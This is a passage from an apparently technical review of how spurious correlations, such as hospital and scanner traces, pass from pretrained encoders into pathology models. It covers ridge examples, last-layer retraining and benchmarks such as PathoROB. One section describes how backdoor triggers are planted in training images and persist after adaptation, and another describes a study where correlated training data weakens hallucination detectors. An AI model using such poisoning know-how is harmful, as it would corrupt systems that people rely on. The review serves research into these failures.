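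Users of a frozen foundation model normally start with a new head, so any inherited association must be in the encoder. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the artefact and *x*₂ is the tissue feature. On images without the artefact, this number tracks the tissue perfectly, so the new head gives it positive weight. When the artefact appears, it shifts the output three times as far as the tissue feature does. A linear head cannot subtract the artefact, even if the training data include it in both classes, because the encoder has merged the two signals into one number. A larger embedding usually gives the head other numbers it can use to cancel the artefact, but the cancellation may be incomplete. This fits Salman and colleagues' finding that balanced target data did not fully remove a planted bias when the encoder was frozen, but did remove it under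 full fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned model can also rely on spurious features from both pretraining and the fine-tuning data. *LEVI* derives this for a linear model that starts with a weight on one spurious feature from pretraining, then learns a different one during fine-tuning while keeping the old weight. In the paper's tests on film and product recommendation, a fine-tuned language model generalised worse to shifted data than either the pretrained model or a model trained from scratch. Reliance on both sets of spurious features could explain this result, though fine-tuning may also have damaged useful features.

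### How reuse multiplies the fault

The scale of the hospital trace, γ, belongs to the encoder, so every frozen-encoder task inherits it. The correlation *r* belongs to each task's training data. The ridge formulas show how the two combine. These are the error rates on conflicting slides, with the other settings as before:

| Correlation *r* in the task's training data | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
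| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 19% |

At *r* = 0, the downstream model gives the hospital no weight, whatever its scale, and the remaining errors come from noise in the biological feature. With the large trace, errors rise increasingly fast as the correlation strengthens. So a team whose data have a correlation of 0.2 may see nothing alarming and recommend the encoder to a team whose data have one of 0.8.

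Tasks also differ in how clearly the tissue shows the answer. At *r* = 0.4 and γ = 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 raises the error rate on conflicting slides from 30 to 65 per cent. A classifier that used only the biology would be wrong on 31 per cent of slides at the higher variance. Predicting a mutation from tissue is usually harder than recognising a tumour, so a hospital trace that barely affects a tumour classifier could dominate a mutation test built on the same encoder.

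Reducing γ once would help every later task, whereas correcting *r* takes separate work and new data for each task. Heads that share an encoder also tend to make the same mistakes. If two heads both learned to associate hospital A with severe disease, both will tend to overstate the severity of its slides, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models with independent features.

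### Small labelled sets

Foundation models are most attractive where labels are scarce, and scarcity makes the shortcut harder to detect and correct. With 50 slides and a correlation of 0.8 between hospital and diagnosis, only about five slides contradict the hospital rule, and two or three unusual tumours among them could hide the biological pattern. Small samples also produce larger chance correlations. If hospital and diagnosis are unrelated in the population, their correlation in a random sample of *n* slides typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.14 for 50 slides and 0.03 for 1,000. Cutting each slide into thousands of tiles doesn't help, because all its tiles come from the same hospital.

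Bombari and Mondelli show that, with many features, ridge regression behaves as if its penalty were larger than the λ the developer set. The gap is wider with fewer examples. For 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance and λ = 0.1, their equation gives an effective penalty of about 0.17 with 2,000 examples and about 1.18 with 500.

Whether a larger penalty increases reliance on the hospital depends on the scales of the two features. In the two-feature example, the ratio *v*₂/*v*₁ is *r*σ²/(1 − *r*²) with no penalty and approaches *r*γ²/α² as the penalty grows. At *r* = 0.8 and σ² = 1, a larger penalty makes the head rely relatively more on the hospital if the hospital's scale is more than about 1.7 times that of biology, and relatively less if it is below that. Small datasets are therefore worst for encoders in which the hospital already dominates.

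A more complex head does not avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide network with fixed random first-layer weights behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, even if the developer sets no penalty. This built-in penalty is larger when there are fewer examples. In their experiments, ordinary two-layer networks trained with almost no penalty still relied substantially on colour or background.

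### Retrieval and clustering

Some uses of an embedding, such as retrieval and clustering, involve no head. In retrieval, a pathologist submits an image and the software returns the images with the nearest embeddings. Clustering groups images by the distance between their embeddings. Neither uses diagnostic labels, so no training step reduces the weight on the hospital towards zero, even in a perfectly balanced collection.

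In the two-feature embedding, two slides with the same diagnosis from different hospitals have an average squared distance of 4γ² + 2α²σ². For slides with different diagnoses from the same hospital, it is 4α² + 2α²σ². If γ = 2 and α = σ² = 1, these distances are 18 and 6. A search for slides similar to a malignant one from hospital A would tend to return benign slides from A before malignant slides from B. Grouping the slides into two compact clusters would separate them by hospital. But a head trained on this embedding with *r* = 0 would give the hospital no weight.

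Errors in released models fit this account. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* found that mistakes in classifying cancer types were not random, and attributed them to images of other classes from the same hospital. Developers can reduce the problem by learning a new distance measure from balanced labelled data, but this requires labels, which retrieval and clustering were supposed to make unnecessary.

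### Retraining only the last layer

If a head with *r* = 0 does not use the hospital, the encoder may not need repair. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that networks trained on biased data often learn the core features well but give the spurious ones too much weight in the final layer. They discard that layer and train a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size.

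Part of their evidence comes from Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the background usually matches the bird. They trained a network on a version with no mismatched images. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4 per cent, but rose to 94 per cent when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background instead.

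Retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two with images and two with text:

| Dataset | Label | Confounder | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
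| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The ridge example shows the same pattern. With γ = 1, retraining on balanced data lowers the error on conflicting slides from 82 to 16 per cent but raises the average error at the original hospitals from 8 to 16 per cent, because the model no longer benefits from the shortcut there.

The remedy works only if the new layer can recover the core feature from the embedding. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, where the object determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 99 per cent of training images, a new layer could recover the object almost as well as a network trained on the object alone. At 100 per cent, the new layer could still recover the object for some pairings of digit and object, but not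 when the object was a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

A downstream model can also rely on a confounder because the core feature is weakly encoded. *Freeze then Train* (2022) concludes that ordinary training learns core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones, and that a new last layer has more difficulty amplifying a core feature that makes up a small share of the embedding. In the ridge example, a small share corresponds to a small α. The model then needs a large weight to amplify the biological signal, and the penalty discourages large weights.

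The balanced data must include every combination of label and confounder, so someone has to know what the confounder is and record it. Slides often come with the name of the hospital, but a change of stain supplier may go unrecorded. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement by giving extra weight to examples that the original model predicts poorly. These often belong to groups for which the shortcut fails, but in pathology they may also be mislabelled or ambiguous slides. Reweighting also cannot fill in a missing combination, such as benign slides from a hospital that supplied none.

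Kirichenko and colleagues also got better results from held-out data than from the network's training data. Because their balanced sets were small, they used a penalty that removes irrelevant features. It is unclear why held-out data help so much. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* notes that held-out data can improve worst-group accuracy even when they are as imbalanced as the training set. Its initial hypothesis was neural collapse, in which the embeddings of a class's training examples bunch together late in training, but its experiments did not support that explanation.

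In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the whole network on the task before replacing its last layer. A frozen foundation model has had no such training, so its embedding may represent the diagnosis less clearly. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) studied fixed pretrained embeddings. Removing spurious features before training a linear head on biased data helped, but the head still performed worse than one trained on unbiased data. Balanced labels therefore seem valuable for frozen encoders too.

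Retraining only the last layer is sometimes not enough to stop a model from relying on a confounder. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflicted, the original network followed shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4 per cent.

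Balancing slides from hospitals A and B may not protect against scanner effects at hospital C, which contributed no training data. Balancing removes the benefit of using differences between A and B, but it doesn't limit the weight on a direction in the embedding that C's scanner affects and the scanners at A and B do not. If that direction also carries useful information about tissue at A and B, the head may give it substantial weight, and C's scanner will then shift the predictions.

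## Experiments that plant a correlation in the pretraining data

Nobody knows every association in the data used to pretrain a released encoder. Researchers have therefore planted correlations in pretraining data, adapted the resulting encoder to a new task, and compared it with a similarly adapted encoder that was pretrained without the planted correlation.

### The yellow square

The method comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to random training images and relabels them as one chosen class. A network trained on the altered dataset outputs that class whenever the trigger appears. As Salman and colleagues acknowledge, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had already found in *BadNets* (2017) that a network can stay highly sensitive to a trigger after it is adapted to a new task whose data do not contain the trigger.

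Salman and colleagues built on this work in 2022 by planting a milder correlation. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which span 118 classes, and to no other pictures. All the labels remained correct. They trained one ResNet-18, a small image network, on this version of ImageNet and another on a clean version. They then adapted both networks to target tasks drawn from eleven standard datasets, which cover subjects such as birds, food and aircraft. The target training images contained no squares.

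They measured the effect with the attack success rate, which is the probability that the square turns a correct answer into a wrong one:

ASR = Pr[ *C*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *y* | *C*(*x*) = *y* ]

Here *C* is the classifier, *x* is an image with label *y*, and *T* adds the square. If a model classifies 900 test images correctly and gets 180 of those wrong once the square is added, its attack success rate is 20 per cent. The rate counts misclassifications into any class, so it also works for tasks without a dog class. The clean network's rate is the baseline, because the square hides part of the image and can cause some errors in any model.

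With a frozen encoder, the attack success rate was consistently higher when the pretraining data had contained squares. The same was true under full fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller. Only the encoder's weights were frozen, so the running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values could still adjust to the new data.

### How often and how reliably the cue appears

Putting squares on more of the dog images made the original ImageNet classifier more sensitive to the square. Squares on a small share of the pretraining images were enough for this effect to transfer when the model was adapted to a new task, but adding more did not consistently strengthen the transferred effect.

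Salman and colleagues concluded that the strength of the correlation does not affect the adapted model's sensitivity. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, because the square appeared only on dogs, so every image with a square showed a dog at every frequency they tested. This was true both with squares on 10 per cent of the dogs, where Cramér's V between square and dog is about 0.30, and with squares on all of them, where it is 1. Sensitivity may have shown no trend because a network needs few examples to learn a feature that detects the square. Further examples may mainly change how the network's last layer uses that feature, and developers replace that layer when they adapt the network.

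Stojnić and colleagues instead varied how reliable the cue was. They used JPEG compression, which leaves traces in an image that people rarely notice. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. Each image received its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise, so Cramér's V was roughly equal to *p*. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

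As *p* rose, probes recovered the compression setting more accurately from the embeddings, and differences in compression interfered more with nearest-neighbour classification. Probes also recovered how an image had been resized and which company had made the camera more accurately, although the planted correlation involved only compression. The network seems to have learned to encode low-level traces in general.

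Strong correlations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. But when the test images followed the same compression rule as the training images, accuracy increased with *p*. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings at *p* = 1, two example classes were almost completely mixed, and the images separated by compression setting instead.

This clear trend does not contradict the lack of a trend in the yellow-square experiment. Stojnić and colleagues varied a different property of the cue, and they examined the embeddings directly instead of adapting the encoders to separate downstream tasks. They describe the effect on such tasks as an open question.

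### Balancing the target data

Salman and colleagues also tested whether better target data could undo the planted association. They added the square at random to target training images from all classes, so it gave no information about the label. This removed the square's effect under full fine-tuning, but only part of it with a frozen encoder.

In pathology, the pretrained model is usually kept frozen, so balancing slides by hospital and diagnosis may not be enough if pretraining has already linked hospital-specific signals to features of cancer.

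### People, gender and tennis balls

A yellow square is an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural ones. The dog-and-cat experiment described earlier used everyday scenes from MS-COCO. The learned link between people and dogs persisted whether the encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned. The comparison network, trained only on pictures without people, also reacted slightly to pictures with people, even before adaptation. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in those pictures caused this.

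For faces, they trained networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to tell old from young. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.6 between age and gender. The unbiased set had 2,500 faces in each group. They then adapted the networks to three target sets of 10,000 faces, which were all female, 80 per cent female or half female. Within each gender, half the faces were old and half young.

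On all three target sets, the network with biased pretraining remained more sensitive to gender than the one with unbiased pretraining, both with frozen encoders and with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on balanced data had removed the effect of the square but not that of gender. One reason may be that gender changes many parts of a face, including some that also indicate age, whereas a square is easy to separate from the rest of the picture. Another may be that pretraining and fine-tuning used the same task. The biased network already classified many faces correctly, so further training may have changed it little.

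The last group of experiments used ordinary ImageNet models, with no correlation planted in the pretraining data. An ImageNet classifier tends to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a yellow circle, and "chain-link fence" when it contains a chain pattern. Salman and colleagues pasted these shapes onto images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that include neither tennis balls nor fences. The shapes shifted the predictions of models adapted from ImageNet towards certain classes, with both frozen encoders and full fine-tuning. They barely affected models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Results were similar on several other target datasets, such as those of birds and of indoor and outdoor scenes.

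These cases show that the effect does not require tampering with the data, but the comparison is weaker. A pretrained model differs from one trained from scratch in everything it learned from ImageNet, not only in its association between yellow circles and tennis balls. A fairer comparison would use a network pretrained on ImageNet without the tennis-ball class. A yellow circle is also a reasonable cue for a tennis ball, so the transferred feature may have been a useful one that caused problems in a new setting.

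### Correcting inherited bias with fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2023. They fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-50 networks and searched for the training settings that worked best on validation data for each kind of task.

In their first experiment, Wang and Russakovsky planted a sensitivity to gender by pretraining a network to tell men from women in CelebA. They pretrained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false-positive rate between women and men, for example how much more often a model wrongly detects eyebags on men than on women.

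The gender-trained network was more biased than the most biased control for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, but not for seven other attributes. Networks were more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to learn than gender. Both effects were statistically significant, but they rest on only 22 observations and have wide confidence intervals. They match the ridge example, in which the model put more weight on the hospital as its correlation with the label rose and as the biological feature became noisier.

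More fine-tuning data usually reduced the inherited bias. The gender-trained and control networks reached similar levels of bias after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. But on a version of MS-COCO in which objects correlated strongly with gender, the gap between the two kinds of network widened as the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that this happened because keeping the association helped the model on the skewed data.

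They then tried to reduce bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an encoder pretrained with MoCo, a contrastive method, on 1,024 images in which women made up 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the people with eyebags. In the test data, the share was 20 per cent. They changed the fine-tuning share once by selecting different images and once by giving some of the existing images more weight. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with eyebags above a random image without them. The bias columns show how many percentage points higher the false-positive rate was for men.

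| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, different images | Bias, different images | AUC, reweighted images | Bias, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test data) | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Moving from 20 to 30 per cent cut the bias by about two-fifths with different images and by about a quarter with reweighting, with almost no loss of accuracy. With only 128 fine-tuning images, larger changes were needed. In a similar test on chairs in MS-COCO, moving from 20 to 40 per cent reduced the false-positive gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 without lowering the AUC.

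Changing the fine-tuning data also reduced the effects of underrepresentation in pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained networks on one of two versions of a category, such as blond or brown hair within "light hair", then fine-tuned them on both. After fine-tuning on 128 images, networks that had not seen a version during pretraining scored 0.124 lower in AUC on it than networks that had. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036. In another test, the version underrepresented in pretraining made up 10 per cent of the positive fine-tuning examples. Raising that share to 30 per cent closed the gap for 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images and for 8 of 12 with 1,024.

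### How far the two results conflict

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This explains only part of the difference, since Salman and colleagues also found persistent bias under full fine-tuning. The two papers also used different kinds of target data.

| Confounder in the target training data | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
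|---|---|---|
| Absent | Associations with the square, people and gender persist | The same associations persist, more weakly for the square |
| Present, but unrelated to the label | The square's effect partly persists; gender's persists | The square's effect disappears; gender's persists |
| Related to the label, but less than in the test data | Neither paper tested this | Bias falls sharply |

The first two rows come from Salman and colleagues, and the last comes from Wang and Russakovsky. Most of the findings are compatible because examples that contradict an old association weaken it more than data that leave out the confounder. Training a new head on a frozen encoder also makes less use of such examples than full fine-tuning can.

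The main conflict is over gender in CelebA under full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues still found inherited bias with 10,000 balanced target images, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for their networks to converge on the eyebags task. This may be because Salman and colleagues used the same task for pretraining and fine-tuning, or because they used one fixed set of training settings for CelebA, which may have changed the weights less than settings chosen by a search. Neither paper tested these explanations.

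The eyebag results also do not show how much of the corrected bias was inherited, because there was no clean version of the MoCo encoder for comparison and the fine-tuning data themselves linked eyebags to men. Moving from 20 to 40 per cent weakened an association that the model was learning from those data, and may also have overwritten one inherited from pretraining. The convergence between the gender-trained and control networks is better evidence that fine-tuning can erase inherited bias.

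The results of Salman and colleagues are more relevant to a frozen pathology encoder. Wang and Russakovsky did not freeze any layers, and they describe their results as an upper bound on the effect of fine-tuning.

### Larger image encoders

No published study appears to have repeated the yellow-square experiment on a large self-supervised encoder. Pretraining such a model twice, once with the planted correlation and once without, would be expensive. Studies of larger encoders have instead looked for biases the models already had.

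Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied social bias in CLIP encoders. From 29 released models, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to a language model to answer questions about images and write captions, and trained only a small two-layer network between the encoder and the language model. They then ranked the ten models by bias before and after this training, and compared the rankings for 28 combinations of bias measure, task and demographic attribute.

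None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). A frozen encoder therefore does not guarantee that differences in bias will reappear predictably downstream. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the two-layer network, which learns from a large amount of data to convert every encoder's embeddings into input for the same language model. The average similarity between the models' representation spaces rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it.

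This is limited evidence against inheritance. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the study could detect only strong relationships. It also had no unbiased CLIP for comparison. If all ten encoders passed on the same bias, comparing their rankings would not detect it. The models became more similar after training, but this could happen with or without a shared bias.

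*SpurLens* (2025) provides some evidence that a frozen encoder can account for errors in a larger system. It compared the accuracy of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on images with and without a misleading cue. Simple classifiers trained on the output of the model's image encoder had about the same average accuracy gap as the full model, but the gaps matched less closely for individual classes, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Because the cues were natural, the experiment cannot show whether the classifiers' gap came from the encoder's pretraining or from correlations in the images used to train the classifiers.

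### Family names in a language model

Researchers can control a language model's pretraining text more completely by inventing the facts in it. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created profiles of 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each, including birthplace, university and employer. With probability ρ, an attribute followed from the person's surname (for example, names ending in "-kov" went with Russian birthplaces), and otherwise it was random.

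They pretrained language models with 11 million to 1.06 billion parameters on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of that group. They also continued pretraining SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of the profiles and web text.

As ρ rose, the models more often gave the answer suggested by the surname when asked about people who were not in the training data. This made hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact, harder to detect, because many detectors assume that a model is less certain when it is guessing. With 100 possible birthplaces, the best guess about an unknown person has a 1 per cent chance of being right at ρ = 0 under the rule that generated the profiles, while a guess based on the surname has a 90 per cent chance at ρ = 0.9. A model that has learned the rule at ρ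 = 0.9 will be almost as confident about an unknown person as about someone whose profile it has memorised.

To test detectors, Wang and colleagues took people from the pretraining data and created new people by changing their middle names. Some detectors distinguished answers about the two groups well at ρ = 0. By ρ = 0.9, most detectors performed poorly, including probes that looked inside the model for signs of a false answer.

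The paper supports this with a theorem about kernel regression, a method that predicts an input's label from similar training examples. In one region of the input space, labels of +1 or −1 follow a pattern 99 per cent of the time, so the best prediction on average is 0.98 or −0.98. Under the theorem's assumptions, predictions for new inputs in this region approach those values as the training set grows, even if the method fits every training example exactly. A detector that flags predictions with a magnitude below some threshold lower than 0.98 will miss them. A method that only memorised the training examples would make detection easy, but it could not generalise.

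Refusal fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about people it has not learned about, also worked less well as ρ rose. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. At higher ρ, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. This happened in models with about a billion parameters as well as in models with about 100 million.

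The experiment shows that a correlation in the training data can make a later attempt at correction fail, but it does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The fine-tuning questions were about people from the pretraining set, so surnames predicted attributes as reliably in fine-tuning as in pretraining. In a separate test, the researchers planted a correlation between the wording of a question and a person's profession only in the fine-tuning data. Detection and refusal again got worse, so this kind of failure does not require a planted correlation in the pretraining data.

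Wang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in GPT-5 and three other models that were current in 2025. Since they could not control those models' training data, they used how often two names or terms appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for ρ. When terms appeared together more often, the models' answers tended to be more confident and more consistent, and in the two models where they tested detectors, the detectors tended to be worse at catching errors. For example, when asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which shares far fewer articles with the term "computer scientist". But terms that often appear together may also be better known, which could itself raise confidence.

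*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* tried to break associations between events and answers by replacing the events in reasoning problems with random letters, in both fine-tuning and testing. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, models with about 3 billion parameters did better on unfamiliar problems than models given standard fine-tuning. This is consistent with pretraining having linked certain events to certain answers. However, random letters also keep a model from learning new links during fine-tuning, so the improvement does not show whether the original errors came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

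### Planted associations and hospital signatures

These experiments show that an association planted in a pretraining corpus can persist after adaptation, but not that hospital signatures enter pathology encoders in this way. In the image experiments with a planted correlation, the encoders learned from labels, and the cue was useful because it helped predict a label. Most pathology encoders learn without labels, so the stain can help with their training task even if it is unrelated to disease.

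When Stojnić and colleagues gave every image a random compression setting (*p* = 0), a probe could recover the setting at little better than chance, and less well than from a network trained on the original ImageNet. For a network trained on labels, removing the correlation therefore removed nearly all trace of the setting. Hospital signatures do not seem to depend on such a correlation, because the network described earlier could identify the institution that a slide came from even though it was pretrained on non-medical objects, with no link between hospitals and diagnoses to learn.

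The attack success rate also differs from a hospital probe because it measures whether the square changes a model's answers, not whether the encoder represents the square. A clean encoder may represent the square just as well without linking it to dogs. These experiments are therefore most relevant to pathology encoders trained on captions or diagnostic reports, since such text can link a hospital to a diagnosis.

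A more direct test would recolour the same slides in the styles of several hospitals to make two corpora, then pretrain a self-supervised encoder on each. The style would be random in the first corpus and depend on the diagnosis in the second. Any hospital information in the first encoder could not come from a correlation between style and diagnosis, so the difference between the two encoders would measure what that correlation adds.

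## Measurements of hospital signals in released pathology encoders

Anyone who has an encoder's weights can run slides of known origin through it and examine the embeddings, whereas usually only its developer can repeat the pretraining on a different corpus. To measure the hospital signal, researchers either train probes to predict the hospital from the embeddings or check whether each image's nearest neighbours share its diagnosis or its hospital. The nearest-neighbour check shows which of the two has more influence on how images are grouped in the representation space.

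### Predicting the hospital

In January 2025, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* compared ten released pathology encoders on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour slides. The tiles covered five cancer types and five institutions. Logistic regression on the frozen embeddings identified the institution with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the encoder, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83 per cent.

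Two features of the dataset complicate these results. Each slide supplied ten tiles, and the study doesn't specify whether its cross-validation kept tiles from the same slide in the same fold. If it didn't, a probe could have learned to recognise individual slides. Five of the 25 combinations of institution and cancer type were also missing, and two institutions supplied only three of the five cancer types, so a probe for cancer type could benefit from recognising the institution. Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy on both tasks, but according to the study, such accuracy on cancer type may not hold at a new hospital.

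Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, set a harder task with more institutions. On lung tissue from 12 institutions, a classifier identified the source with 72 per cent accuracy from UNI's features, 59 per cent from Prov-GigaPath's and 52 per cent from Virchow's. On kidney tissue from eight institutions, the figures were 79, 77 and 74 per cent. These accuracies are far above chance but lower than those for the same three encoders in the five-institution study. Accuracy depends on how many hospitals the classifier must separate and how different their slides look, so we can't compare figures from different datasets directly.

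### Four kinds of neighbour

Neighbour scores start from one image, the anchor, and compare its biological class and hospital with those of its neighbours. In the standard labels, the first letter shows whether the two images have the same (S) or another (O) biological class, and the second letter does the same for the hospital. For a malignant tile from hospital A, the four types are:

| Type | Neighbour | What explains its closeness |
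|---|---|---|
| SS | Malignant, hospital A | Biology, hospital or both |
| SO | Malignant, hospital B | Biology |
| OS | Benign, hospital A | Hospital |
| OO | Benign, hospital B | Neither |

These types correspond to the four edge weights *r*, *c*, *s* and *o* in the theory of spurious connectivity. The theory predicts that OS neighbours will be closer than SO neighbours if *s* exceeds *c*.

The January 2025 study introduced the first robustness index. It took the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile, added up each type across the dataset and calculated:

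*R* = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

The score divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same institution. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

Two random tiles in this dataset have a 21 per cent chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing an institution. An encoder that placed tiles at random would therefore score about 1, higher than nine of the ten encoders. The index measures which signal is stronger, not how much biology an embedding contains.

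The study also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among its neighbours. It used breast and colon cancers because all five institutions had supplied both. If the institution had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same institution as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same institution in more than 95 per cent of errors.

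### PathoROB

In June 2026, Jonah Kömen, Edwin de Jong and colleagues published PathoROB, a public benchmark of robustness to hospital differences, in *Nature Communications*. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the benchmark has about 100,000 tiles from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and the team used it to test 20 encoders. It consists of four datasets:

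- Camelyon has tumour and normal tissue from the lymph nodes of breast cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals, with 5,100 tiles for each combination of tissue and hospital.
- TCGA 4×4 has four cancer types from four centres, with 360 tiles for each combination.
- TCGA 2×2 has 94 small groups of two cancer types and two centres, with 300 tiles for each combination. Together, these groups cover 21 cancer types and 26 centres.
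- Tolkach-ESCA has six types of oesophageal tissue from three centres, with 500 tiles for each combination.

Each dataset contains every combination of hospital and diagnosis equally often, so a probe for one can't gain accuracy by detecting the other.

BIFOLD reports that linear probes predict the hospital with an average accuracy of 88 to 98 per cent across three of the datasets, depending on the encoder.

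PathoROB also redefined the robustness index (RI) to leave out the SS neighbours, whose closeness could have either cause:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

This version runs from 0, where every informative neighbour shares only the hospital, to 1, where all of them share only the biology. The first index has no upper limit, and the two scales are easy to confuse. If the tiles in a dataset have, on average, 30 SS, 4 SO, 12 OS and 4 OO neighbours, the first index is 34/42, or 0.81, which looks close to balance. PathoROB's index is 4/16, or 0.25, because three-quarters of the informative neighbours share only the hospital. For the same set of neighbours, a score above 1 on the first scale always means a score above 0.5 on the second. A score of 0.93 means that the hospital has slightly more influence than biology on the first scale, but that biology dominates on the second.

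Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, give the range of scores in PathoROB's preprint as 0.463 to 0.877. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, ran the benchmark again on ten encoders before trying to improve them. Six of their baseline scores show how much the result depends on the dataset:

| Encoder | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach-ESCA | Average |
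|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Virchow2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

On Camelyon, 98 per cent of Phikon-v2's informative neighbours share the hospital and not the diagnosis, although the model's average of 0.47 is close to balance. Camelyon's two hospitals used different scanners, and their slides differ visibly in colour.

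The neutral value also varies between datasets. In Camelyon and TCGA 4×4, every tile has equal numbers of possible SO and OS neighbours, so an encoder that placed tiles at random would score 0.5. In Tolkach-ESCA, each tile has about 1,000 possible SO neighbours (one tissue type at two other centres) and 2,500 possible OS neighbours (five other tissue types at one centre), so random placement would score about 0.29. Most encoders score highest on Tolkach-ESCA despite its lower neutral value, so the hospital probably has less influence there.

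### Tiles that the robustness index leaves out

The RI uses only a tile's *k* nearest neighbours, and PathoROB's method for choosing *k* causes a problem. For each encoder, the method finds the *k* at which a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies the biological class most accurately. It then uses the median of these values for every encoder. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (July 2026) applied this method to 20 encoders on Camelyon and got *k* = 11.

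SS neighbours make up 86 to 93 per cent of the neighbourhoods chosen in this way, and they don't count towards the RI. The nearest SO or OS neighbour was typically about the 149th closest tile, outside the window of 11. A tile with no SO or OS neighbours in the window adds nothing to the score, so the RI covered only 10 to 46 per cent of the tiles, depending on the encoder. Different encoders were therefore scored on different tiles.

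The exclusion is partly defensible. If a tile's 11 nearest neighbours all share its diagnosis and hospital, a search that returns 11 images won't mislead anyone. But for a user at a new hospital, the reference collection may contain no neighbours that share both, and the result would then depend on more distant ones.

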